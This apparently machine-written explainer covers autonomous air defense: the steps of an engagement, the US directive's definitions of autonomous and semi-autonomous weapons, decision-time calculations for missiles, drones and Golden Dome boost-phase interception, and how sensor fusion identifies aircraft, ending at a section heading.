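# Autonomous AI air defense: what fielding it requires and how humans decide to delegate the decision to fire

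## What an autonomous air defense system is and who may order it to fire

Air defense means detecting and defeating hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones, so it includes missile defense and drone defense. Armies use it to protect cities, bases and troops, and navies use it to protect ships. A system usually combines sensors, most often radars, with computers that track objects in the sky and weapons that range from rapid-firing guns to guided missiles and radio jammers.

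For most of the twentieth century, a person ordered each shot. Around 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without human approval. Many armed forces now own air defense weapons with such an automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a human stops it. A commander who switches it on delegates, meaning that the machine carries out engagements within set limits without a human approving each one. (An engagement is firing at one target or trying to defeat it in some other way, such as jamming.) The commander gains speed but accepts some risk of a false engagement, an attack on something that should not be a target, such as an airliner or a friendly jet.

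Much of the argument over these weapons is about definitions. "Autonomous" can describe a gun that runs on fixed rules or a drone interceptor with a neural network, and "human control" can mean pressing the firing button or having chosen the settings the day before. These differences are easier to see in a single engagement.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield, and an object appears at the edge of its radar's range. The engagement then has seven steps, whether people or software carry them out.

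1. Detect. The radar receives an echo, and software separates it from rain, birds and the ground. Operators choose which part of the sky to search and how sensitive the radar should be, but they rarely take part in the detection itself.
2. Track. The computer joins successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed and presumed identity. An operator can delete a false track, or merge two that belong to the same object.
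3. Identify. The software or an operator labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes the object's speed, height and route, and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An operator can overrule the label or ask another unit what it sees.
4. Decide. Someone with the right to do so orders the engagement, or the software goes ahead because the track meets criteria that someone approved earlier.
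5. Assign a weapon. The computer works out which launcher or gun can reach the target, and when. An operator can change the choice, for instance to save expensive missiles for a worse threat.
6. Fire. A person presses the button or the software sends the launch command. Humans may still have a say after that. US air defenders distinguish "cease fire", which stops new shots and leaves missiles in flight to continue, from "hold fire", an emergency order to stop the missiles in flight as well where the equipment permits it.
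7. Assess. The sensors show whether the target is still flying. If it is, the battery goes back to the decision and may shoot again; if it gets through, it is a leaker.

Computers have long done most of the detecting, tracking and assigning of weapons, and few people object. The disputes are about identification and the decision to fire, which are hard to separate. When an operator relies on the software's "hostile" label to decide whether to fire, her control is limited by her ability to check that label. These steps also leave out much of the human influence, because people chose the battery's site, the criteria and the mode before the object appeared.

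### Engagement authority, rules of engagement and weapons control status

Engagement authority is the right of a named level of command to order forces to engage a target. In US practice, it starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it to an area air defense commander. It can then pass to regional commanders and sometimes to a single ship or battery. Delegating it saves the time a request up the chain would take, but higher commanders see more of the sky and know more about which friendly aircraft are in it.

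Air defenders used a form of delegation long before they had computers that could fire. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters approves each engagement, while under decentralized control, the unit decides when to fire within its orders and headquarters steps in only to prevent a mistake. In both cases, unit commanders keep the right to defend their own unit. A US air defense unit is said to be in "autonomous operation" when it loses contact with its headquarters and its own commander takes over the decision to fire, but this older term does not refer to automation.

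Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that lay down in what circumstances, and with what limits, forces may use force. Engagement authority settles who may give the order, and the rules settle when that person may give it. Within the rules, commanders use a short code, the weapons control status, to tell units how freely they may shoot:

- Under weapons hold, a unit fires only in self-defense or on a direct order.
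- Under weapons tight, it fires only at targets that it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, it may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly.

In practice, weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat an unidentified track, such as a light aircraft with a dead radio and no IFF reply. Under weapons tight, the battery must hold fire until someone establishes that the aircraft is hostile, whereas weapons free lets it shoot down any aircraft not established as friendly. Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of target. Setting free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft, for example, makes sense because airliners do not fly like ballistic missiles.

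A human crew can apply a word like "tight" with some common sense, but a system in automatic mode needs the same instruction as settings for speeds, heights, sectors and how to treat unidentified objects. Whoever approves those settings and turns the mode on has in effect ordered, in advance, every engagement they permit. The machine has no authority of its own, so the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the system to act with care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

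### The loop terms and the Pentagon's definitions

Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, so the system does not fire if the operator does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself unless the person watching it steps in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagements.

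The directive, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

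A weapon system is semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the targets, however much else the computers do. The Department of Defense defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the missile to the target, which covers nearly all of the seven steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, accordingly describes the definitions as based on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology.

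The phrase "specific target group" matters in air defense because targets often arrive together. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a type of aircraft does not. An operator who looks at twelve approaching drones and approves an attack on those twelve has selected a group, and the system that shoots them down one after another can remain semi-autonomous. If the operator instead approves fire at every drone of that model for the next six hours, the operator has not selected a specific target or group in the directive's sense, and the system is autonomous for those six hours.

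Cases between those two examples are harder to classify. Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes one from ground warfare. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to hunt for the individual tanks. The twelve drones can scatter much faster than tanks. If they split up and four more objects join them, a person or software must determine which tracks the approval for "that group" still covers.

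The two vocabularies also don't match exactly. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised ones, but the directive counts supervised systems as a kind of autonomous system. A Phalanx gun with an attentive crew is therefore autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, while someone using the loop terms may say it is not "fully autonomous". Both are right by their own definitions, so an official's denial of having autonomous weapons may depend on which definition the official is using.

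The directive's general standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, though many think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to use a weapon that then operates autonomously.

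These definitions may soon change, or may already have. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum is dated June 5, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline fell in early September 2026.

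### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

Phalanx is autonomous but uses nothing that most people would now call AI. Its radar measures how an object moves, and its computer uses fixed limits to check whether the object is fast enough, is getting closer, and is on a path that threatens the ship. If the object meets these criteria, the gun fires. Engineers wrote the rules, and after an incident they can in principle trace which one led to the shot.

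Newer systems, especially those built against small drones, often use machine learning to classify what the sensors pick up. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled examples, such as camera images or radar echoes of birds and quadcopters, until it labels most of them correctly. The network then gives each new object a score, such as 0.93 for "drone", and someone has to choose how high the score must be before the system treats the object as a target. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to tell a gull from a quadcopter, so engineers can find out how accurate it is only by testing it. The test results apply in the field only to the extent that conditions there resemble the test data.

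Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can use either fixed rules or learned software. For example, a semi-autonomous system may use a learned classifier to mark drones on a screen and leave each decision to fire to the operator. Fixed rules do not guarantee safety, as accidents with Phalanx have shown. Learned software mostly changes the kind of mistake to expect. A fixed rule can fail in situations its writers did not foresee. A neural network can also misclassify an object that looks ordinary to a human, and its confidence score may not reveal the error.

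The distinction helps in reading official statements. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on a revised US doctrine for choosing targets, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a human on the loop. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes rule-based weapons such as Phalanx, which does both in automatic mode. The statement does not mean that a human approves every shot the US military fires.

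Chatbots and related AI models are very different software from a small network trained to recognize drones in radar data, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, partly because the company would not allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough for that use. As of April, the Congressional Research Service found no public indication that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

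### Four cases that strain the definitions

Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous because, once the crew turns it on, it selects and engages targets without further input. It is also operator-supervised if someone can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. That person must be able to notice a mistake and press the stop button in time, which may be realistic when the crew is at the console and the target is slow and distant, but may not be when a missile is seconds away. If the sailor on watch has left the console, the human is out of the loop, so the system's category can change from one minute to the next with no change to its hardware or software. If the crew sets Phalanx to wait for permission before each burst, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon treats a system with both kinds of mode as autonomous when deciding what approval it needs.

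No human steers a homing missile after launch, and its seeker may lock on to a target only after it has left the launcher, so it could home on the wrong aircraft. The Department of Defense nevertheless classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the only objects in the seeker's field of search when it switches on are the ones the operator selected. This condition is easy to meet in an empty sky, but it limits when a crew can fire over a busy front, where friendly drones may cross the missile's path. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy drone, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars, and it arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because the drone, not an operator, picks out the particular radar. An ordinary homing missile is also part of an autonomous system if a battery in automatic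 mode launches it, because no operator has selected the target. The classification therefore depends on the whole process from detection to impact.

The battle-management program is harder to classify. It ranks the tracks, recommends which to engage and proposes a weapon for each. Suppose the operator has accepted every recommendation for a year. The system is formally semi-autonomous because he selects each target, but the program may in effect be selecting the targets while he only presses a key. That would be an extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The definition does not distinguish this from real selection by the operator, because it sets no standard for how carefully he must choose. His acceptance record does not settle the question either, since the program may have been right every time. A better test would be to insert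 wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many he rejects. If he rejects none, he is in the loop in name only. The directive's other requirements, on training, on displays that operators can understand and on appropriate human judgment, give an inspector more to check than the definition does.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it can be unclear whether software counts as part of one. Software that only draws a map probably falls outside the directive, while software that passes commands to launchers is hard to consider separate from the weapon. Just Security expects this problem to grow as autonomy moves from individual weapons into the networks that connect them. A small change to the program can also change how the system is classified. If the program is changed to fire after ten seconds without an answer, the operator goes from approving shots to vetoing them,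 and the system goes from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised.

The last kind of system could act alone, but policy requires human approval. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a strike drone made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target. Used this way, the Altius is semi-autonomous, much like a missile battery whose crew always leaves the automatic mode off.

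The directive applies a stricter test for approval than for use. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the extra scrutiny given to autonomous systems, only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A battery with an official automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous for approval even if no crew ever selects that mode. The stricter test seems right, because a single order can lift a rule against using a mode, while adding a mode to software that lacks it takes longer. But the word "intended" leaves a gap for a weapon that can operate autonomously but has no declared mode for it, and restraint in that case depends on policy. The Department of Defense covers part of the gap by forbidding its regional commanders to use or modify a system in ways that require senior approval until they have that approval.

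### Developing, deploying and switching on

People who ask whether a military "should have" autonomous air defense often run together three decisions that different people take at different times.

Developing a system means committing money and engineers to building it. For major US programs, the Department of Defense considers formal development to begin at Milestone B, a fixed decision point in the acquisition process. For others, it begins at the end of the technology maturation phase. Deploying a system, or "fielding" it in Pentagon language, means making it available for operational use outside tests and exercises. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before each of these steps, though supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt. A commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, and may make that decision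 several times in one night.

Each decision needs its own evidence. Officials who approve development have a design and a plan for testing it. By the time of deployment there should be test results, and the question is whether they apply to the place and the threat. The commander who switches the system on needs to know what is in the air at that moment. A system can be rightly approved for development and deployment and still be wrong to switch on while a delayed airliner crosses its sector. The directive also requires the commander to use the system in keeping with its design, testing and approval. If engineers tested the automatic mode only against cruise missiles at sea, those tests do not justify using it against drones over a town.

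A government can approve air defense systems faster without changing the rules for using them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026, to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. He set a goal of cutting some approvals for tested systems to days or weeks, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use, so a unit could receive a new system within weeks and still lack permission to fire it. Under Hegseth's principles, delivery counts as success only if operators also have the training, policies and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely.

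Developers can also leave open questions that later decisions depend on. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey was not specific to air defense, so it is weak evidence about any one weapon. But if no one monitors a learned classifier after deployment, the officer who switches the system on cannot know whether the error rate from last year's tests still holds for the drones and weather she faces.

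## How little time an attack leaves for a human decision

Commanders accept uncertainty of this kind mainly because an attack may leave them no time for anything better. The usual argument for delegation runs as follows:

1. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs to decide.
2. A machine can respond in the time there is.
3. Failing to fire would bring a grave loss, such as a sunken ship or a destroyed city.
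4. Commanders should therefore let the machine fire.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument from speed supports delegation only for attacks that leave a human too little time to decide. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the case only for "a specific class of decisions", where the difference in speed between attacker and defender is becoming decisive. A battery may face a supersonic missile and, an hour later, a slow aircraft that nobody can identify, and speed is a reason to delegate the decision to fire only for the missile.

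### A time budget for one missile

A missile that skims the waves is hard for a ship to stop because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. The distance at which a radar can first detect it is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in meters.

The factor of 4.12 comes from the geometry of a sphere, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because the atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downward. For a radar 20 m above the water, a missile flying at 5 m comes over the horizon about 28 km away. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 800 m/s it takes 35 seconds.

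The crew can't spend all of that time on deciding. Suppose the radar and its software need 10 seconds to form a track and label it, and the ship's interceptors average 600 m/s. The crew wants to hit the missile at least 2 km away, since debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship, and it needs 5 seconds to see whether a shot has worked. These are illustrative round numbers, not data from a real ship. Working backwards from 2 km gives the latest moment for each step.

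| Seconds after the missile crosses the horizon | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Track and label ready | 10 | 10 |
| Latest launch that leaves time for a second shot | 70 | 9 |
| Latest launch of a last shot | 82 | 29 |
| Missile is 2 km away | 85 | 32 |
| Missile hits the ship | 92 | 35 |
| **Time to decide, keeping the second shot** | **60** | **none** |
| **Time to decide, with one shot only** | **72** | **19** |

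Against a single subsonic missile, an alert officer has about a minute, enough to look at the track and perhaps ask another ship about it, so the first premise is false for that attack. Against the faster missile, it is too late for a second shot by the time the track is ready, but the officer still has 19 seconds to approve one shot.

The crew can therefore estimate how much her delay reduces the chance of stopping the missile. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, having one shot instead of two lowers that chance from 91% to 70%. Automatic fire would not recover the second shot in this example, because the 10 seconds of tracking already leave too little time for it. With interceptors that average 900 m/s, the officer would have about 6 seconds to decide before losing the second shot. She could also approve two interceptors at once, which restores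 the 91% chance but may waste one. Whether an attack leaves "less time than a person needs" thus depends partly on how many interceptors the crew is willing to use.

Whether this is enough time also depends on what the decision involves. Pressing a button takes a second or two, while calling another unit to ask about an unidentified aircraft can take longer than the fast missile's whole flight. The table assumes that the officer is already watching her console when the missile crosses the horizon.

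### When the targets are slow but numerous

Drones give far more warning than missiles, but if enough arrive at once, an operator won't have time to decide on each one. Suppose one operator needs 20 seconds to check a track and approve a shot. Twenty drones appear together 10 km away, flying at 50 m/s, and the guns must engage each one before it comes within 2 km. The drones cover those 8 km in 160 seconds, so the operator can approve shots at only eight of them. The other twelve get through because the operator has no time to check them.

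A steady stream of drones can have the same effect more slowly. If one arrives every 30 seconds, the operator finishes with each drone before the next appears. If one arrives every 15 seconds, each drone waits 5 seconds longer than the one before it. About ten minutes into an attack that at first seemed under control, the thirtieth drone crosses the 2 km line before he has approved the shot. From then on, he can handle at most three of every four drones.

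Irregular arrivals lengthen the wait. If drones come every 25 seconds on average but at random moments, the operator is busy only 80% of the time, but the standard queueing formula still gives an average wait of 40 seconds. This is because drones sometimes bunch together, and the operator can't use idle time to deal with drones that haven't arrived yet. A commander who plans for the average rate will have too few operators when drones bunch together.

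In this example, software that decides in one second could approve shots at all twenty drones in 20 seconds, but that helps only if the weapon can keep up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) point out in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that a laser engages one target at a time and must hold its beam on each for seconds. If a weapon needs 25 seconds per target, it can deal with only six drones in the 160 seconds, even when software approves every shot immediately. With the operator, it can deal with five, because it waits 20 seconds for his first approval, and after that he approves shots faster than it can fire them. Removing him from the decision would therefore stop just one more drone. Before delegating, a commander should find out which step is the slowest.

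Large attacks also strain launchers and stocks of interceptors. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, called the size and complexity of combined salvos "a very tough problem" at an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He discussed larger numbers of cheaper interceptors and better battle management.

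### Firing in time and firing well

The second premise, that a machine can respond in time, supports the argument only if the machine also picks the right targets and its shots are likely to stop them. Speed is not evidence of either, because a rule that fired at everything on the radar would also be very fast.

The third premise also holds much better in some cases than in others. A missile heading for a ship with 300 people aboard could cause a grave loss, while a small drone heading for an empty runway may do little damage. The loss also counts in full only if the object really is an attack. If it is an airliner, firing would be a disaster that holding fire avoids. The argument is therefore strongest when time is short, the object is almost certainly hostile, a hit is likely and the damage would be enormous.

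### Golden Dome and the boost phase

Golden Dome, the US program to defend the homeland against missiles, is the hardest case because one part of it would leave people almost no time to decide, and the attack could be nuclear. President Trump's order of January 27, 2025, which started the program, called for interceptors in space that can hit missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026).

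General Michael Guetlein, the director of Golden Dome, estimated that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035 in his written testimony to the Senate, *On Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and that Guetlein said this estimate did not reflect what he is building. He plans a first stage by 2028, to defend against limited attacks, and the full system by 2035.

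An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes, during which it is a single object with a bright exhaust. Later it releases its warheads, perhaps along with decoys, and they coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward*, a contractor's case for space-based interceptors, argues that one hit before the release can destroy several warheads that would otherwise take a barrage of interceptors to stop. Planners are considering interceptors in orbit because those on land, ships or aircraft often can't reach the missile in time from a safe place.

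The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by independent physicists, calculates the timing for two North Korean missiles. With modern sensors, the defense would detect a liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch. At about 65 seconds it would have a firing solution, a prediction of the missile's path good enough to launch an interceptor. To protect the whole continental United States, the interceptor would have to hit by about 260 seconds. The solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns faster. The defense would detect it at about 30 seconds and have a firing solution at about 45, and the interceptor would have to hit by about 145.

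Those figures allow no time for deliberation. The interceptors would launch "almost automatically", as soon as the firing solution was ready. The physicists call any delay after that "decision time". People could use it to check whether the object is an ICBM or a trick, to estimate its path better, or to resolve doubts about how the defense is working. The physicists calculated how many interceptors a constellation would need with no decision time and with 30 seconds of it.

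| North Korean launch | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The defense needs so many interceptors because they keep moving in orbit, and most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Waiting raises the number further because an interceptor that leaves later can't fly as far before the deadline, and the area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. If waiting cuts the reach by a third, each interceptor covers four ninths of its former area, so the defense needs 2.25 times as many, which is the ratio of 36,000 to 16,000. Against the slower-burning Hwasong-15, 30 seconds is a smaller share of the flight, so the increase is only about 38%.

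Physics does not rule out a human decision in the boost phase, but allowing 30 seconds for one would require about 20,000 more space-based interceptors against ten solid-fueled missiles. In the physicists' model, the same wait would leave ships and drones off North Korea with no safe position from which even a fast interceptor could stop a Hwasong-18 launched from the assumed north-central site. The physicists' estimates for space-based interceptors are optimistic because they leave out the defense of Alaska and northern parts of the mainland and do not consider a Russian or Chinese attack.

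The 30 seconds would be useful. North Korea could launch decoy rockets alongside real missiles, and a system that fires at once could waste interceptors on them. Even a successful hit may leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short and explodes in China, Russia or Canada. The physicists note that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over thinly populated land, but a president might still want a say in whether to fire.

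Giving up the human decision also might not produce an effective defense. Stein and colleagues argue that space-based interceptors would be expensive, brittle and easy to circumvent. In July 2025, Guetlein said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible* that engineers have proven the physics but not that they can build the interceptors affordably or at scale. If they can't, the defense won't be effective however fast the software is.

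If a boost-phase shot misses, a later shot could still save the city. The coasting phase gives people many minutes to approve another attempt, although decoys make interception harder and the physicists rate the current US defense against ICBMs as weak. A commander could delegate the boost-phase shots and keep human approval for the later ones.

### What officials and contractors have said

Statements about AI in Golden Dome range from advising people to replacing them. In March 2025, Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano described an early step in which the Army would list what each operator does at each terminal, find the data behind those decisions, and then write algorithms to process the data (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). That plan could lead to AI that advises operators or AI that replaces them. In February 2026, an official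 described AI in an advisory role, where it can "rapidly present options to decision-makers" (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026).

Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that Pentagon slides mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials didn't explain what it would mean in practice. At a symposium the same week, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cutting the crew from about a dozen people to two. But he also said the software would recommend intercepts. If a person must accept each recommendation, that person is still in the loop, so it is unclear from his remarks whether a person or the software would decide to fire.

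Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, made the strongest claim: that the timelines leave no room for a human in or on the loop, and that only "fully autonomous command and control" would work. She was speaking at an August 2025 event, transcribed in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025). As evidence, she gave a calculation for one interceptor chasing one hypersonic missile, which can maneuver and flies at more than five times the speed of sound. In that calculation, less than about seven seconds pass between the last update the interceptor receives in flight and the moment its own sensor finds the target.

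Porter concludes too much from that figure, because the seven seconds come after launch, when any homing missile has to find its target by itself. Nobody can help steer the missile at the end, but a person may well have approved the launch beforehand. Her other reasons are better. She expects an attack by Russia or China to involve many missiles at once, with jammed communications and false data, so that a command center could lose contact with parts of the defense. A request for approval might then never arrive, even if there were time to answer it.

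According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, Guetlein said on September 14, 2026, that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. In his written testimony in April, he did not say who would approve a shot. Other officials have put more weight on speed. In La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, describes an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds.

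The sliding scale has a weakness in the boost phase, because a surprise attack begins in peacetime. If the system is still waiting for human approval, the first missiles may be out of reach of boost-phase interceptors before anyone changes the setting. The Pentagon could keep boost-phase shots automatic at all times, build enough interceptors to allow for a delay, or accept that the later layers must deal with the first salvo. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers a change in the setting.

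### Alternatives to full delegation

Critics of the speed argument reply that defenders can gain more time. The most direct way is to detect the missile earlier. Doubling the height of the ship's radar to 40 m adds only about 8 km to its horizon, or less than 10 seconds against the fast missile. But a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives nearly five minutes, though this falls back to 35 seconds if the aircraft has to leave. The ship also needs the aircraft's data to aim beyond its own horizon. Porter says the United States has already demonstrated this against one or two targets, but that doing it against many at once, with unreliable links, is much harder.

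For the boost phase, the physicists suggest that better sensors and machine learning might speed up the estimate of a missile's path, though nobody has quantified by how much. AI would then give people more time to decide instead of taking the decision from them. The program's managers would still be tempted to use the saved time to field fewer interceptors, because removing 30 seconds of human decision time reduces the number needed by thousands.

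More operators would help against a large group of drones. Three people dividing the twenty drones among them could clear the whole group in 140 seconds if they don't pick the same targets. Extra operators would not help against a single fast missile, because three officers can't decide faster than one. The Pentagon, however, is moving toward smaller crews. Wald presented a smaller crew as an advantage, and the official quoted by Breaking Defense said that more autonomy would reduce staffing and therefore running costs. Where time is short because there are too few operators, the argument for delegating the decision to fire is partly about saving money.

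Decision aids shorten the human's task but leave the decision to fire to a person. If software gathers the evidence and the drone operator needs 5 seconds per target instead of 20, he can clear all twenty drones in 100 seconds. If software cuts tracking on the ship from 10 seconds to 4, the officer gains about 5 seconds to approve a first shot and still have time for a second. But in 5 seconds a person can do little more than agree or refuse, and whether that is a real check depends on how well people supervise machines under such time pressure.

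A related option is to launch automatically and let a person cancel the shot, which leaves some time for a human decision. A space-based interceptor fired at a Hwasong-18 after 45 seconds could have up to 100 seconds before it must hit, and an officer could use some of that time to call it off. Cancelling requires a working link to the interceptor, which must be able to turn away or destroy itself. A cancelled shot would still use up the interceptor, and another country might mistake the launch for an attack.

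When an attack is too fast for a person to decide during it, the main alternative is advance authorization, in which a commander approves the machine's limits beforehand. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend this for Golden Dome and cite Israel's Home Front Command, whose computers can send a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, under rules that people have already written and rehearsed. The comparison holds for speed but not for the consequences of a mistake, because firing in error may kill people, whereas a false warning sends them to a shelter.

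The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* notes that software in military space systems now acts in milliseconds on rules people wrote months earlier, before anyone accountable can reconstruct what it decided. A commander can reduce that problem by approving the rules again each day, or each hour when airliners are nearby, but someone still has to write rules for cases nobody has seen yet. For example, an order to fire at any ICBM heading for the United States does not settle what to do about a track that might be a launch or might be debris. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to resolve that case, among others, before the first interceptor is in orbit.

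## Telling hostile aircraft from friendly and civilian ones

Rules that people approve in advance use labels such as "hostile aircraft", so they work only if the labels are right. Because no sensor measures hostility, crews and software infer it from several kinds of evidence, any of which can be missing or wrong.

### What each kind of evidence shows

Radar measures an object's position and speed, and usually its height. That is enough to tell a ballistic missile from an airliner, because no airliner flies at several kilometers a second, but often not enough to tell a fighter from an airliner, since a fighter can cruise at an airliner's speed and height. The strength of the echo is a poor guide to size because it changes with the angle of view. Some radars also detect the flicker of spinning propellers, which helps to separate a quadcopter from a gull at short range. The echo doesn't show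 who owns the aircraft or what its pilot intends.

A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. The transponder, the device that sends the encrypted reply, may be broken or loaded with an expired key. The pilot may have switched it off to avoid detection, or the aircraft's wing may block the antenna in a turn. An airliner can't answer an encrypted military query. A former US fighter pilot interviewed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should go and look at the aircraft, and that a silent transponder alone does not justify an attack.

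Airliners carry civilian transponders, which answer air traffic control with a four-digit code and the aircraft's height. Most airliners also broadcast their identity and their position from satellite navigation about once a second. An air defense unit can pick up these broadcasts with a cheap receiver, but they are unencrypted, so an attacker could imitate one. Jamming satellite navigation can also make a real airliner report the wrong position. Military aircraft also use civilian codes when they fly among civilian traffic.

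Flight plans and air corridors show where airliners should be, but flights can be delayed, and a hostile pilot can fly down a corridor. Cameras can show the shape of a nearby aircraft, and infrared sensors can do so even at night, but cloud blocks both. Even a good view may reveal only the type of aircraft, which several countries may fly. People also misjudge what they see. In 1994, the pilots of two US F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026).

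### How software joins the evidence into one track

Combining these sources is called sensor fusion. The software first converts every report to a common time and coordinate system. It then decides which reports belong to the same object before combining their information about its identity.

The middle step, matching transponder replies to radar tracks, depends on the distance between the reported positions and the errors in each. Suppose the radar's position for an object is typically off by 400 m and the transponder's by 300 m. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the two reports for a single aircraft is √(400² + 300²) = 500 m. Reports 600 m apart could easily come from one aircraft, while reports 2,500 m apart almost certainly come from two. But if two aircraft fly 500 m apart, the software can attach one's friendly reply to the other's track and label the wrong aircraft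 friendly with high confidence.

Fusion can also count the same evidence twice. If one ship labels a track hostile and a second ship passes the label on, a third may treat the two reports as independent. An operator who sees only the final label can't tell whether it rests on several independent sources or on one source repeated. An error in a shared input, such as the radar's recorded position, can also spoil every comparison that relies on it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in 28 air defense systems, argues that real human control requires, among other things, that operators understand a system's known weaknesses, such as trouble classifying tracks.

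### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

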